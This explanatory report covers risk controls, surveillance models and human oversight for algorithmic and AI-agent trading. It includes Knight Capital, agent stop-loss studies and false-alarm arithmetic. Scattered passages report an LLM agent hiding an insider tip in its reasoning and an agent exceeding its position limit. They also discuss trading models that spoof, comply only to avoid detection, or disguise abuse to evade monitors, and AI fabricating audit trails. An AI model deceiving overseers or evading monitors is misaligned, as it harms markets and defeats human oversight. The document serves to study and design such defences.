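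The American counterpart is Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains that the rule applies to brokers and dealers with market access, including when they send orders for customers. Their controls must be "reasonably designed" to block duplicate orders, orders with the wrong price or size, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds. The rule leaves more of the design to the broker than RTS 6 does, which names the mechanisms a firm must have, and a regulator may not discover that the design was unreasonable until something has gone wrong.

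### What a kill switch does

RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the venues it uses. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Without this information, a bank with one faulty algorithm would have to guess which orders to cancel, or cancel all of them.

Cancelling orders doesn't stop the program that produces them, and a program stuck in a loop might replace them within milliseconds. A separate article of RTS 6, on business continuity, requires firms to be able to shut down the algorithm without creating disorderly trading.

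A kill switch can't undo a trade either. If the algorithm has bought 300,000 shares too many, the firm still owns them. For a market maker, pressing the switch can increase the risk. Suppose it has just bought $5 million of shares and is selling futures to protect itself against a fall in their price. The switch cancels the futures order and leaves the firm with the shares and no protection. Under RTS 6, firms are therefore expected to have arrangements for managing the remaining orders and positions. Deciding who presses the switch, and when, is a problem for human oversight.

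### Knight Capital

The SEC's order against Knight Capital describes in unusual detail what happens when these checks are missing. Old code and a mistake in installing its replacement caused the failure, which involved no AI.

Knight was an American broker that accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. Its router, SMARS, received parent orders and sent child orders to the market to fill them. In 2003 Knight stopped using a SMARS function called Power Peg, but left its code on the servers. Power Peg had used a running count of executed shares to stop once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that count to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which would now keep sending child orders after the parent order was filled if it was used again.

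In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. This was safe only if Knight removed the old Power Peg code from every server. Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Knight didn't require a second person to check the work, and nobody noticed the mistake.

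On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to millions of child orders and 4 million trades, for more than 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and owing $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

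The errors also affected other traders. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

Knight had warnings before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

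Several checks could still have limited the damage, but Knight either didn't have them or hadn't connected them to the router.

| Check | What Knight had on 1 August 2012 |
|---|---|
| Price collar | A limit of 9.5% from the market price, which didn't apply to orders received before the opening, such as the 212 |
| Comparison of orders entering and leaving the router | None |
| Position limit | $2 million on the account where the unmatched trades piled up, with no link to any automatic block |
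| Capital limit for the whole firm | None that could block orders |
| Monitoring screen | Showed positions but not their limits, sent no automatic alerts and lagged in heavy trading |
| Procedure for halting the router | None |

Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but couldn't quickly tell what was causing them. While looking for the fault in the live system, the technology team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This made the problem worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too.

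Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the SEC's first enforcement action under the market access rule, according to the SEC (2013). The rule had applied to Knight since 2011, and Knight's own review had concluded that the firm complied. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk accidentally used test data to generate real quotes. It fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The case is strong evidence that enforced limits matter, and a reason not to assume that a firm has them just because the law requires them.

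### What a $20 million cap limits

Suppose a trading system may own at most $20 million of shares, or owe at most $20 million of shares it has sold short. If a malfunction makes it buy everything it can, it stops at $20 million. Knight lost about 6.9% of the combined size of its positions. At that rate, the capped system would lose about $1.4 million. The comparison is rough, but it shows how much damage a crude limit can prevent.

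The cap doesn't limit how much Val, Hall's imaginary trader, buys and sells in a day. Val could own $20 million of a share, flip its signal, and sell $40 million to end up $20 million short, all within the cap. If trading costs 0.1% of the amount traded, each flip costs $40,000 and a hundred flips in a day cost $4 million. The firm needs a loss limit or a throttle to stop this. A short position is also riskier than its size suggests, because the short seller loses twice the position's original value if the share price triples.

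Now suppose the system works perfectly and has learned to spoof. To buy 10,000 shares at about $50 each, it places 20 fake orders to sell 500 shares each just above the market price. These let it buy two cents a share cheaper, saving $200. Even if the firm counts both the $500,000 purchase and the $500,000 of fake orders, the total is 5% of the cap. Each fake order is worth about $25,000 and sits close to the market price, so it passes the size caps and the collar. Placing and cancelling the fake orders takes 40 messages, less than one a second if spread over a minute. Repeating this 200 times a day saves $40,000, and no loss limit will stop the system because it is making money.

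The firm could lower the cap below $1 million, but this would block a lot of honest trading, and the system could respond with smaller orders. Stricter message limits would also block honest trading, because market makers constantly cancel and replace their quotes. The limits measure price, size and frequency, and a spoofer's order can be identical to an honest one on all three.

Fixed rules can prevent some misconduct. RTS 6 requires firms to block orders from a trader who lacks permission to trade the instrument, so a bank could list the companies it is advising on mergers and bar its LLM agent from trading their shares. This would prevent the insider trades in Onyame and colleagues' experiments if the company were on the list. But an agent that finds a hint of a merger in a stray message could trade before anyone updates the list. None of these checks would stop an agent from giving its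 manager a false report, because a report isn't an order.

### Agents behind an execution layer

*The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how such limits work with AI agents. It examines 2,627 positions, mostly in cryptocurrencies, that four agents opened and closed between 12 February and 27 August 2026. All its authors work for Hygentra AI, which built the agents and wants to sell agentic trading to private investors and brokers.

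In each agent, an AI model followed a written prompt that set out its strategy and risk rules. The model chose what to trade, in which direction, and at what price to take a profit or cut a loss. A separate execution engine opened and closed the positions. About 82% of the positions were simulated using live prices, and the other 483 involved real orders on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange.

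The main result concerns stops, the prices at which the engine should close a losing position. If a position has a stop at a 1% loss and actually loses 1.2%, then 1 percentage point of the loss is inside the stop and 0.2 points are outside. Of the total losses, 97.5% were inside the stops. Small overshoots barely affect this figure, so it makes the stops look more reliable than they were. Depending on the agent, between 1.7% and 12.5% of losing trades went past the stop by more than 0.05 percentage points.

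The agents also didn't widen their stops or trade more often after a loss, which people tend to do. One agent kept to its stops about as well as the others but still lost money on average, so the limits contained its losses without making its strategy profitable.

Each agent was allowed at most five open positions at once. The agents kept to this limit in 23 of 24 runs, but in the other run an agent reached seven and stayed above five for 28 days. Naja and colleagues describe the limit as part of the agent's prompt, and whatever else was supposed to enforce it didn't block the sixth position. A limit that exists only in a language model's prompt is neither what ESMA calls a hard block, which traders can't override, nor a soft block, which only warns them.

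In the other exception, someone at the company disabled stop execution during an infrastructure migration. Stops remained off from 13 to 25 August, a period that included a sharp rise in the market. Other processes closed 30 positions during that period, which improved the results of at least two agents. The improvement was luck, and anyone looking only at profits could easily have missed the failure.

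The study had no comparison group of agents without the execution layer, so it can't measure how much difference the layer made. A simulated stop is also easier to execute at the set price than a real one, because in a falling market there may be no buyer at that price. The data lack position sizes for about 89% of the trades, so nobody can use them to calculate how much an account would have lost. The study supports the claim that ordinary code can keep most of an AI agent's losses close to a preset level in fairly favourable conditions. It did not test for spoofing or any other misconduct.

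### Do outside limits make AI rules unnecessary?

FMSB argues that existing guidance on models leaves no clear need for a separate regulatory framework for AI. It adds that trading controls "sit outside the AI layer" and cap the risk a model can take, whatever happens inside it.

This argument is convincing for runaway trading. A position cap blocks the same order whether it comes from Power Peg or from a neural network, and a rule written for one kind of AI could be out of date within a year. If Knight's router had used reinforcement learning, it would have needed the same checks that were missing.

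The argument is weaker when the harm doesn't grow with the size of the order, as with spoofing, which pre-trade controls were not designed to catch. FMSB acknowledges that a market-making agent in its own example could discover spoofing by itself, and it calls for controls that detect prohibited patterns. RTS 6 already requires systems that watch for disorderly trading to raise an alert within five seconds, while a separate surveillance system looks for manipulation and may deliver its alerts at the start of the next trading day.

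AI may not need its own law, because spoofing is already illegal whoever or whatever does it, and firms must look for it in all their trading. ESMA explains how the existing rules apply to AI. Firms should set limits that account for every signal a model could produce, including signals from reinforcement learning and generative AI. For a model like Val, that would mean preparing for the jump from "buy" to "strong sell" as well as for an average day.

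ESMA also interprets RTS 6 as requiring firms to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, which conflicts somewhat with FMSB's preference for monitoring outputs. The EU's AI Act adds little to these rules because it doesn't currently classify AI-based trading as high-risk, though its list of high-risk uses is reviewed every year.

Of the existing rules, those on testing fit AI least well. Firms must retest an algorithm after a material change, which makes sense for a program that changes only when someone edits it, but an agent that learns from its own trades can change every day. ESMA warns that small recalibrations can add up to an untested material change, and suggests that firms consider a new test after retraining a model. It leaves firms to decide whether an agent that updates overnight needs retesting every morning, every month, or only once its behaviour has visibly changed.

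## Supervision by other AI models

Fixed limits can't distinguish a spoofer's fake order from an honest one. Spoofing shows up as a pattern across many orders, such as sell orders that vanish whenever the trader has finished buying. Machine learning is good at finding patterns, so an AI model can catch some of the abuse that limits let through. But abuse is so rare among the millions of orders in a busy market that even a very accurate model can raise far more false alarms than true ones, and these false alarms take up analysts' time or make firms lose trades.

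### Four things people call AI supervision

A bank that describes its trading as "supervised by AI" might use a surveillance model to search past trading for abuse, a pre-trade monitor to check an order or an agent's reasoning before the agent acts, or AI agents to test each strategy in a simulated market before release. Regulators also run their own models on data from many firms.

| Type | What it examines | When | What it leads to |
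|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance model | Past orders and trades | Seconds to a day afterwards | An alert for compliance staff |
| Pre-trade monitor | A proposed order, sometimes with the agent's reasoning | Before the order reaches the market | Approval, a block or a referral to a person |
| Test simulation | A whole strategy in an artificial market | Before release and after changes | Release or further work |
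| Regulator's AI | Reports and market data from many firms | After the trading | Questions to a firm or an investigation |

A surveillance model turns a stretch of trading into a few numbers, combines them into a score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Nandi and colleagues, who built the TradeGauntlet market simulator, trained a simple one on seven measurements of each trading session. One was the share of its displayed orders that the trader cancelled. Another was the share it cancelled within 30 seconds of making a trade in the opposite direction. Their model uses logistic regression, which estimates the probability of abuse as

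p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where z is a weighted sum of the measurements. Training on labelled examples sets the weights.

Suppose training produces z = −6 + 4c + 5t (the weights are invented), where c is the share of orders the trader cancelled and t is the share it cancelled just after an opposite trade. A spoofer that cancels all its fake orders as soon as it has bought has c = 1 and t = 1, so z is 3 and p is 0.95. For a slow market maker that cancels 90% of its quotes, but only 20% just after a trade, p is 0.20. For a busy market maker that cancels 98%, and 50% just after a trade, p is 0.60. With a threshold of 0.5, the model flags both the spoofer and the honest, busy market maker. The firm could raise the threshold to 0.7 to avoid flagging the market maker, but it would miss any spoofer with a p of 0.65.

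A pre-trade monitor checks orders before they go out, and for an LLM agent it can be a second language model. Suppose the agent tries to buy 5,000 shares in a company, and its messages include a tip about an unannounced merger. The firm's software holds the order and sends it to the monitor with the agent's instructions, messages and written reasoning. The monitor answers a fixed question, such as whether the order relies on information the public doesn't have. The software then releases the order, blocks it or refers it to a person.

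In Onyame and colleagues' insider-trading experiment, one agent wrote in its reasoning that it had to hide the tip. A monitor that read this reasoning could have caught the agent, while one that saw only the order would have had no reason to object. Reading the reasoning helps only if it reflects what actually drives the order. A reinforcement learning router doesn't write any reasoning, so its monitor can check only the orders and the market data.

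A test simulation runs the whole strategy in an artificial market and records what it does. In TradeGauntlet, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 received the state of the order book, their open orders, their completed trades and the reasons for any rejections once a minute for 12 minutes. Nandi and colleagues ran the models through the same market events with and without each control, so they could attribute a difference in the results to the control. The 1,680 sessions cost $18.60, about a cent each. At that price, a firm could repeat the test after every update to an agent that keeps learning.

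The results depend on how realistic the artificial market is. Real one-minute price changes were two to four times as volatile as those in TradeGauntlet. In TradeGauntlet's standard settings, a larger display of orders moves the price more, but when the researchers tested this in ABIDES, the simulator Byrd used, a display six times as large moved the price no further within a second.

A test in a realistic market may still miss the behaviour that matters. Hall imagines a second trading system, "Flo", which profits from predicting other traders rather than from estimating what assets are worth. Flo might learn that turmoil is profitable and behave normally until a crisis arrives. A test in ordinary conditions would miss this, so Hall wants stress tests that search for such hidden tendencies and wants firms to keep repeating them.

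### Teaching the rules to the trader

Another approach is to train the trading model itself on the rule book, but this doesn't add a second system that could catch the model's mistakes. Hall suggests a method that the AI developer Anthropic published in 2022. A model evaluates its own answers against a written list of principles, and training then makes its answers follow those principles more closely. For a trading model, the list would be the rules of the regulator or the exchange.

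Hall is cautiously optimistic about this. He thinks firms would have to keep reinforcing the rules, since a model that keeps learning can forget them. They would also have to test whether the model values compliance itself or just "not getting caught". A model that only avoids getting caught will behave well wherever the monitor checks, so the monitor will report no problems.

Nandi and colleagues tried a much simpler control, adding a one-sentence reminder about conduct to the model's prompt. With no other control in place, Sonnet's orders traded against each other in 10 of 30 market-making sessions without the reminder and in 2 of 30 with it. Haiku rarely made this mistake even without the reminder, which cut its trading by about a fifth with no detectable benefit. A reminder that works for one model may therefore only make another trade less.

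### The argument for machines checking machines

The argument for AI supervision has two premises. The first is that trading produces too much data, too quickly, for people to check, so only a machine can keep up. The second is that checking a trade is easier than making one, so the monitor can be less capable than the system it watches. If both are true, a firm could keep control of a trading system that no person can follow.

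The FCA does have too much data for people to read row by row. *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, a speech by the FCA's chief executive (Rathi, 2026), puts the regulator's data at a billion rows a day. Someone reading one row a second for eight hours would read 28,800 rows, so the FCA would need almost 35,000 readers.

But this only shows that the FCA needs software, which doesn't have to be an AI model. An ordinary program that counts cancelled orders can also process a billion rows. AI is worth adding only if it detects abuse that such a program misses.

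The AI monitors that can take the most context into account are too slow for the fastest trading systems. Logistic regression can score an order in far less than a millisecond because it takes only a handful of multiplications. A large language model can take seconds to read an agent's messages and reasoning, which is fast enough for an agent that trades a few times an hour but too slow for a market maker that changes its quotes many times a second.

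There are good reasons to think checking is easier than trading. The trader has to find one good action among a huge number of possible ones, while the monitor judges only the action in front of it and doesn't have to make money. A surveillance model also has hindsight, because it can look at whether the trader went on to cancel the order. Whether this is enough depends on the failure:

- When DeepSeek V4 Pro broke the 10% price rule, a checker only had to compare two numbers. Ordinary code does this perfectly.
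- A fake order looks honest when the trader places it. Checking is hard for a pre-trade monitor and easier for a surveillance model, which can look at what happened next.
- An insider trade is easy to recognise if the monitor can read the same messages as the agent, and close to impossible if it can't.
- If Val, Hall's imaginary value trader, suddenly sells its government bonds, a monitor can't tell error from insight without valuing bonds about as well as Val does. A firm with such a monitor could trade on the monitor's opinion instead.

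So checking is easiest where the rule is exact, but the firm doesn't need AI for that. An AI monitor is more useful for catching patterns that become visible afterwards, and for supervising LLM agents whose messages and reasoning it can read. It is least useful against an error like Val's.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a surveillance model examines 10 million order sequences a day, each a series of related orders from one trader, and 100 of them are abusive. If the model flags 99% of the abusive sequences and 0.1% of the honest ones, it will flag 99 abusive sequences and about 10,000 honest ones each day.

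It will correctly flag 99 abusive sequences. It will also flag 0.1% of 9,999,900 honest ones, which is about 10,000. The probability that an alert is genuine is

db / (db + f(1 − b))

where d is the detection rate, f is the false-alarm rate and b is the share of sequences that are abusive. With d = 0.99, f = 0.001 and b = 0.00001, the answer is 0.98%. Roughly 99 alerts in 100 are false.

If an analyst needs ten minutes for each alert, the day's 10,099 alerts take 1,683 hours, or about 210 analysts working eight-hour days. Almost everything they review would be innocent, and how well people would do this job is a question about human oversight.

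The numbers are invented, and the share of alerts that are genuine depends heavily on how common abuse is. If 10,000 of the sequences were abusive, about half the alerts would be genuine. When abuse is as rare as in the example, a higher detection rate hardly helps, because the model already misses only one abusive sequence a day. Reducing false alarms helps far more. If the model flagged only 0.001% of honest sequences, it would raise about 200 alerts a day and the firm would need four analysts.

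A firm can reduce the work more cheaply by grouping alerts, so that 50 alerts about the same market maker become a single case, or by having a second model check everything the first one flags. If the second model keeps 95% of the genuine alerts and 1% of the false ones, 94 genuine and 100 false alerts remain, and four analysts are enough again. This assumes that the two models' errors are independent.

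The same error rates do less harm in some pre-trade monitors. If the monitor blocks one honest order in 1,000, an execution algorithm that is buying 500,000 shares in small pieces can send another. But a market maker might lose the futures order that protects it, as it can with a kill switch. A firm therefore can't judge a monitor's false-alarm rate without knowing which orders it will wrongly block.

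### Detection and false alarms in tests

Nandi and colleagues compared three detectors in their simulated market: a set of hand-written rules that define suspicious patterns, the ratio of order messages to completed trades, and the logistic regression model described above. The spoofing-like sessions came from an automated search for trading patterns that the hand-written rules didn't flag. The honest sessions came from five ordinary trading programs, one of them a large market maker.

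| Detector | Spoofing-like sessions flagged | Large market maker's sessions flagged | Other honest sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 0 of 2,400 | 0 of 100 | 0 of 400 |
| Ratio of messages to trades | 1,816 of 2,400 | 22 of 100 | 1 of 400 |
| Learned model | 2,400 of 2,400 | 15 of 100 | 0 of 400 |
| Any of the three | 2,400 of 2,400 | 23 of 100 | 1 of 400 |

The comparison is biased against the hand-written rules because the search picked sessions that those rules miss. Of 100 spoofing-like sessions chosen at random, the rules flagged 64 and the learned model flagged all 100. This is still a clear advantage for machine learning and supports the claim that a model can recognise abuse that simpler checks miss.

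The perfect score is weak evidence of how the learned model would perform in real markets, though. The model trained on 600 sessions of the same general kind as those in the test. It also relied most heavily on one measurement that separated spoofers from market makers because of how the researchers had written their trading programs, and real spoofers and market makers won't differ so clearly.

The false alarms are more worrying. The learned model flagged 15 of the 500 honest sessions, or 3%, which is 30 times the rate in the example with 210 analysts. All 15 came from the large market maker, which replaces its quotes often. An average rate can therefore hide that one kind of honest business gets nearly all the false alarms. A bank that mainly makes markets would have a false alarm rate closer to 15%.

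Even the absence of false alarms for the other programs does not show that their false-alarm rates are very low. When a test of *n* honest sessions produces no false alarms, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 400 sessions, that is 0.75%. A firm would need about 3,000 independent sessions without a false alarm to claim a rate below 0.1%, and about 300,000 to claim a rate below 0.001%.

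The same research measured how much trading is lost when orders are blocked. One control limited the number and total size of the orders Sonnet could display, and blocked orders that would trade against Sonnet's own, which reduced self-trading to zero. But of the 89 orders the control rejected, only 16 would have traded against Sonnet's own. It rejected 63 because Sonnet was quoting at too many prices and nine because the total size was too large. Sonnet completed about 15% less two-way trading as a result. This control was a set of fixed rules, but an AI monitor that blocked too many orders would reduce a firm's trading in the same way.

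The size limit cut a patient market-making program's trading volume by 31%, with no detectable effect on its profit. But when the researchers halved the limit, a program that buys on a schedule filled 20 percentage points less of its order, and the large market maker could hardly trade. Someone has to set the limit, and the best limit for one honest trader can keep another from trading.

*The Agentic Regulator*, published in December 2025, proposes a much larger system with four layers of "regulatory blocks", which can be anything from a fixed rule to an AI agent. In the first layer, a block beside each trading model can slow it down or cut it off within milliseconds. In the second, blocks combine signals from all of a firm's models and can find spoofing spread across several agents. Regulators run the third layer on anonymised data from many firms, and independent auditors run the fourth.

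The paper illustrates this with a case study on spoofing, which takes detectors from earlier experiments and explains where each would fit. It does not measure how many abusive trades the layers would catch together or how many honest ones they would stop. The design is reasonable in some respects, since no single model has to do everything and the firm-level blocks could detect things that a monitor beside one agent can't.

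Two of its features could also create new problems. The block beside the trading model runs in the same software environment as the model, which makes it fast but means that a crash or an intruder could disable both. Regulators could send compulsory updates to the blocks inside firms, which would let them close a gap across the market very quickly, but a faulty update would spread just as fast.

### Errors that models share

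A second monitor is most useful when it fails in different cases from the first. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of abusive sequences. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same sequence only 1% of the time. In general, when each misses a share *p*, the probability that both miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With ρ = 0.5, the two together miss 5.5% of abusive sequences, more than five times as many as the simple calculation suggests.

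False alarms that both models raise are just as damaging. In the surveillance example, adding a second model cut the number of analysts needed from 210 to four. But if the second model repeats half of the first model's 10,000 false alarms and 1% of the rest, 5,050 remain and the firm needs about 107 analysts.

A monitor may share the trading agent's errors, because models trained on similar data with similar methods may misjudge the same cases. *The Agentic Regulator* points out that financial firms depend heavily on a few outside vendors for their models. The agent and its monitor could even be copies of the same model with different instructions. If a news site wrongly reports that a merger is already public, an agent might rely on the report and buy the shares, and its monitor might approve the order for the same reason.

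The usual response is to use monitors that differ from one another, and *The Agentic Regulator* recommends varying their vendors, their design and how much freedom they have. This is sensible, but it can increase false alarms. In the TradeGauntlet test, using all three detectors together raised the number of sessions with false alarms for the large market maker from 15 to 23. It caught no additional spoofing-like sessions, because the learned model had already flagged them all.

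Competition also works against diversity. Hall expects that once the industry agrees on the best set-up for a trading model, nobody will have a financial reason to fund alternatives. He was talking about systems that trade, but compliance departments that have to justify their budgets will probably all buy the monitor with the best test results too. Market-wide diversity helps everyone, but no single firm has much reason to pay for it.

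### Trading models that adapt

Hall warns that a system will optimise whatever measure its reward contains, even if that measure only approximates what people want. A monitor's score is such a measure. Byrd's penalised agent scored low for spoofing while other traders still lost heavily, so it may have adapted to the score.

One response is to keep the monitor's score out of the trading model's training, so that training doesn't teach the model to evade the monitor. But the firm can still select for evasion when it chooses which strategies to release. Suppose developers produce 100 candidate strategies, ten of which have learned to spoof. The monitor flags nine of the ten, and the firm discards those nine and releases the rest, including the spoofer that the monitor missed. Although the monitor caught 90% of the spoofers in testing, it may therefore catch none in live trading. A firm could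 reduce this problem by keeping a separate detector for live trading and never using it to choose strategies.

One reason for hope is that the monitor can adapt as well. In *The Agentic Regulator*, the model that learned to disguise its spoofing eventually had to become an honest market maker to evade the detector it trained against. This is the desired outcome, but it happened in a simulation where the detector could keep training against the system it had to catch. A firm's surveillance model also has to monitor outside traders, who don't provide their trading programs for it to train against.

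### Too few examples of abuse

A surveillance model learns from labelled examples, and confirmed cases of market abuse are rare. The American derivatives regulator's 16 spoofing cases in 2020 would be a tiny training set, even if each contained many orders. Most abusive sequences of orders in a firm's records are probably labelled "honest" because nobody noticed them, so a model trained on those records learns to treat them as normal.

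Researchers can instead simulate abuse, as Byrd did, and produce as many examples as they like. But the model then learns only what spoofing looks like in the simulator. Nandi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no outside labels of manipulation and point to other research that uses prosecuted cases. Those cases are a big improvement because they are real, but they include only abuse that someone already knew how to find.

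A firm could also train a model without labels to flag any unusual trading. This might catch new kinds of abuse, but unusual trading is mostly innocent. In a market crash almost all trading is unusual, so staff would get a flood of alerts when they had the least time to read them.

New kinds of abuse are a realistic concern. According to Mondaq, an FCA report on future risks warns that current systems may not recognise manipulation that arises from the unintended behaviour of several AI agents together. Nobody could label examples of such behaviour until it had happened and someone had identified it.

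### Who checks the monitor

A monitor may raise no alerts because the trading system is behaving well, because the monitor is not working, or because the firm's controls make an alert impossible. Nandi and colleagues give a simple proof that the third can happen. Suppose a limit stops a trader from displaying more than *m* times the normal quantity of orders, and a detector raises an alert at *k* times that quantity. If *m* is smaller than *k*, the detector can never raise an alert. For example, if the normal quantity is 1,000 shares, the limit is 2,000 and the alert threshold is 3,000, there will be zero alerts every year whether or not the detector works. The board can take a report of zero alerts as evidence that the limit works, but not that the detector does.

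Abuse is too rare for staff to reliably find the monitor's misses by checking a sample of what it let through. In the surveillance example, the model misses one abusive sequence a day out of about 10 million. Staff who reviewed 1,000 unflagged sequences every day would find a missed case about once in 27 years. If the model missed half of all abuse, they would still wait about 200 days to find the first case.

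A better method is for the firm to mix simulated abuse into a test copy of its order data and count how much the monitor flags. This measures detection directly and needs no second AI model. It covers only the kinds of abuse someone thought to include, so it works best as a regular test that the monitor hasn't got worse.

The records that a monitor reads also need protection. Mondaq reports that the FCA's study raises the possibility that AI could fabricate audit trails that hide financial crime from firms and supervisors. A monitor that relies on an LLM agent's own account of its trades could likewise pass on false information. Order records from the exchange are safer evidence because the agent can't edit them.

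People who didn't build the monitor can check it too. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, suggests that people other than the developers should test trading code, and Nandi and colleagues concede that their own evaluation wasn't independent in this way. IOSCO, the international organisation of securities regulators, published a toolkit in May 2026 for supervising AI in capital markets. It covers all types of AI system over their whole life, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026), so it would apply to a firm's monitor as well as its trading model. But the toolkit isn't binding, and regulators with little experience of such models may find it hard to examine a firm's monitor.

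### AI at the regulator

Regulators have an advantage over any firm's monitor because they can combine data from many firms. Rathi said in June 2026 that the FCA was exploring agentic AI as a "first responder" to speed up its monitoring of wholesale markets, alongside its supervisors' judgement.

By November the FCA had announced that it intended to become an "agentic regulator", according to National Law Review's *Agentic AI* (2026). Its first responder agent will supervise about 9,000 small firms that report their wholesale transactions, and the FCA hopes this will free its staff for more complex work. These are plans, so they don't yet show how much abuse the agent will find. Transaction reports describe completed trades. If the agent works mainly from these reports, it will need other data to find spoofing, because a spoofer's fake orders never become trades.

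In July, the FCA's Mills Review recommended a broader "AI-enabled agentic supervisory model". According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the FCA would still supervise individual firms but would also monitor the whole system and give its own staff AI tools. The review covers retail finance rather than trading desks, and it left the FCA's board to decide which recommendations to adopt.

False alarms would also matter here. If an agent checked 9,000 firms every day and wrongly flagged 1% of them, 90 firms a day would have to answer questions about proper trading. For a small firm, that could take up much of its compliance team's week. The Mills Review, quoted in National Law Review, warns that the FCA must set its tolerances so that closer monitoring doesn't discourage innovation, competition or reasonable risk-taking.

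The FCA's plans are ambitious compared with the findings of the most recent international survey, which IOSCO published in June 2026. The 49 authorities that responded oversee more than 75% of the world's securities markets by value, according to Starling Insights' *IOSCO Maps Global SupTech Adoption* (2026). Of these authorities, 92% gave efficiency as a reason for adopting new supervisory technology, and 86% rated cyber and data security risks as a high or critical barrier. Only 4% saw staff redundancy as a barrier, which IOSCO takes as a sign that regulators expect the tools to complement their staff.

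Most of the authorities weren't using advanced AI. IOSCO (2026) reports that they relied mainly on mid-level technology, and that a lack of funding was slowing their plans for machine learning. XBRL International's *IOSCO maps the rise of SupTech, and AI's appetite for good data* (2026) says some were also worried about opaque models and unrepresentative data. XBRL International promotes a standard for machine-readable reports, so it has an interest in stressing good data, but the point is correct. IOSCO collected the answers in early 2025, and some authorities will have adopted more advanced technology since then. *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision* (Davis, 2026) reported in December that agencies were using AI to monitor firms' exposures and communications.

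Regulators also differ widely in how well they can monitor markets. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report on thematic review on technological challenges* (2025), a separate IOSCO review of 34 jurisdictions found in February 2025 that most had made significant progress in market surveillance, but some lacked the organisation and technical skill to do it effectively. Those regulators might gain the most from buying a ready-made AI system, but they would also be the least able to tell whether it works. If they buy it from the same vendors as the firms they supervise, it may miss the same abuse as the firms' own monitors.

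## Human oversight

People control a trading system best when they have time to think, such as when setting its limits, approving a few large trades or cleaning up after a failure. They are much worse at stopping a failure while it is happening, because someone has to notice the problem, understand it, have the authority to act, and act in time. In 2022 Citigroup's London business sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake, although the trader's screen had shown 711 warnings and two teams were responsible for monitoring.

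### Four levels of oversight

IOSCO's May 2026 toolkit sorts AI systems into four levels by how much they can do without a person. The table gives the toolkit's definitions, as reported by Mondaq, and adds examples from trading.

| Level | What the system may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in control | Nothing by itself, since a person decides whether to use its output | A trader reads a price forecast and decides whether to trade |
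| Human in the loop | Act only if a person approves | An LLM agent proposes to buy 5,000 shares and waits for a trader's click |
| Human on the loop | Act unless a person disapproves | A market maker's program changes its quotes while a trader watches |
| Human out of the loop | Act with no human involvement | A private investor's agent trades while the investor is asleep |

Not everyone uses "human in control" this way. *What IOSCO's new AI supervisory toolkit means for regulated trading firms*, a blog post by ipushpull, which sells software to trading desks, uses it for a level at which AI plays no active role.

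A level of oversight describes one decision, and a single trade can involve several decisions. When the pension fund buys its 500,000 shares, a manager approves the whole purchase (in the loop), a trading desk can halt the algorithm as it splits up the order (on the loop), and a router picks an exchange for each slice faster than anyone could object (out of the loop). A firm that reports "a human in the loop" may mean only that a manager approves the purchase. The desk's oversight also depends on someone watching the algorithm, and when nobody is, the human is effectively out of the loop.

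ipushpull claims that no large institution runs agents out of the loop on live trading risk, which matches what FMSB's members say. But the same post explains that IOSCO expects supervisors to work out the level for themselves.

### Before, during and after trading

Oversight before release consists of testing and validation. In model validation, people who didn't build a model check whether it does its job and where it stops working. For example, developers might train the pension fund's volume forecast on trading from 2020 to 2024. Validators would then run it on data from 2025, which wasn't used in training, and compare its errors with those of a simple rule, such as assuming that today's volume will equal last month's daily average. They would also feed it broken data, such as duplicated trades, to see how it responds.

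Trading strategies are hard to validate because a worthless one can show past profits by luck. If developers test 100 worthless strategies and keep those with profits large enough to occur by chance only 5% of the time, about five will pass. Validators therefore have to ask how many strategies failed, which developers have little reason to disclose.

RTS 6, the EU regulation behind the fixed limits, covers all three stages. Before release, a firm must test an algorithm away from the live market, then launch it with preset limits on orders, positions, instruments and venues. During trading, both the trader in charge and a separate risk function must watch it in real time. Once a year, the firm must revalidate its algorithms and controls and run a stress test with twice the highest message traffic of the past six months.

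Bank supervisors also publish guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from a model that is wrong or misused. Britain's guidance is SS1/23, a set of principles from 2023. In February 2026 the AI Consortium discussed how these principles apply to generative models, their prompts and the documents they retrieve, so the details are still open. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the Bank of England intends to build on the principles in 2026.

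The Federal Reserve and two other American agencies amended their model-risk guidance so that it "does not apply to generative or agentic AI", according to Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), a scan of regulatory trends. The guidance would still cover a bank's price forecast but not its LLM agent. The American market access rule partly fills this gap because it covers orders whatever produces them, but it is meant to block bad orders and doesn't require anyone to validate the agent's judgement. The agencies are preparing a request for information on the subject.

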